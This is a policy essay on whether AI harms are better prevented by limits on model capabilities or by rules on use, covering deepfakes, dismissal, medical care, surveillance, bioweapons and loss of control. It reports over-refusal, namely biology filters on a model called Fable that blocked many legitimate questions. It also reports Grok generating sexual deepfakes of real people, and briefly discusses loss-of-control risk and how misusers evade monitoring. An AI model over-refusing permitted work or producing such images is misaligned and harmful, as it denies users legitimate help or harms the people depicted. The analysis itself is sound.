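Which kind of rule better prevents a harm depends on how much of the harm the model does by itself and how many lawful tasks need the same skill. Sexual deepfakes are an easier case than most because blocking them loses almost nothing of value. When Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made such images of real people on request, a rule on users came too late. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that if a trivial prompt produces unlawful material, the control has to be in the model.

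| Harm | Rule best placed to act first | Useful things it would block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair dismissal | Use-based: a person must check the case | Fast decisions, some fairer than a manager's |
| Unsafe care | Use-based: a clinician decides | Immediate treatment decisions when no clinician is free |
| Mass surveillance | Use-based: limits on collecting and searching data | Some criminal investigations |
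| Help with biological weapons | Capability-based: filters and limits on release | Parts of virology and toxicology |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Both: a technical trigger, then limits on internal use | Faster research, including safety research |

A capability-based control can do almost nothing about **unfair dismissal**. Even a spreadsheet can rank warehouse workers by idle time. To prevent the harm by limiting the model, a developer would have to stop it from comparing numbers in a table, which would also prevent its use for most office work. SB 947 can at least require a person to review the decision before a worker loses her job.

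**Unsafe care** is a more mixed case. Regulators can test a product that does one medical job, such as looking for tumors, before hospitals buy it, but not a general model that a doctor consults about anything. For general models, the safeguard has to come when somebody acts on the advice. A filter strict enough to stop all bad medical advice would also stop much good advice, including advice for people who can't afford a doctor.

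**Mass surveillance** depends on ordinary skills, since a model that can summarize a meeting can also summarize a stranger's messages. Suppose a government collects 50 messages a day from each of 10 million people, at 50 tokens a message. That is 25 billion tokens a day, and at 10 cents per million tokens a model could read them all for $2,500. Neither a compute threshold nor the price would prevent this. A law that limits which messages the government may collect and search can apply before a model reads anything, provided that somebody outside the agency can inspect the searches. A narrower tool such as facial recognition is easier to restrict directly, though this would also prevent some searches for missing people.

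Rules on use are weakest against biological weapons. Making them is already illegal, and a fine is unlikely to deter someone willing to kill thousands. A model's refusal to help can work before any harm is done, as can checks on customers' orders by companies that make DNA. But filters also catch honest users, and Fable's caught ordinary questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these interruptions by about 85 percent in testing, so the original filters had been blocking many requests that the company later considered safe. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology and toxicology stayed blocked because they can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, so the blocked users presumably include some researchers working on vaccines and antidotes.

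**Loss of control inside a developer** could happen before any customer sees the model, so a review before release may come too late. A trigger based on training compute can apply earlier, since officials can learn of a large run while it is under way. But the trigger only identifies the model, so to prevent harm, a rule must also limit what the developer lets the model do. That would slow some useful research. Restricting the skill itself would hinder more of it, as Anthropic found when it gave Fable hidden safeguards against helping outsiders develop frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguards visible, but kept them.

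### Using both

The argument for combining capability controls with rules on use is that they have opposite weaknesses. Capability controls can be enforced against a handful of developers, but they become less effective as models get cheaper and people copy them. Rules on use still apply when a model is old, small or free to download, but inspectors can check only a sample of the firms covered. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests treating compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". Crossing the compute threshold would lead to tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training, but wouldn't by itself mean that a model was dangerous. Regulators would also consider whether the developer publishes the weights and how many people use the model. Developers would report incidents, and the agency could update the criteria.

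Two layers of control protect less than they appear to if both fail for the same reason. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model. The model refuses 80 of them, and the supplier's monitoring catches half of the other 20, leaving 10. If 15 of those 20 switched to an open-weight model instead, the supplier could monitor only five and would catch two or three, leaving 17 or 18. An employer that downloads a model to rank its staff also avoids the supplier's monitoring, but a labor inspector can still ask who decided to dismiss somebody.

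Combining both kinds of rules also raises the cost of compliance and can blur responsibility. A hospital might assume that a model is safe for its patients because it passed a government review, while the developer assumes that the hospital will check each use. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving the two firms different duties. The developer can answer for how it trained the model and what its tests found, while the hospital knows who read the model's advice before a patient received treatment, which no test before release can show.
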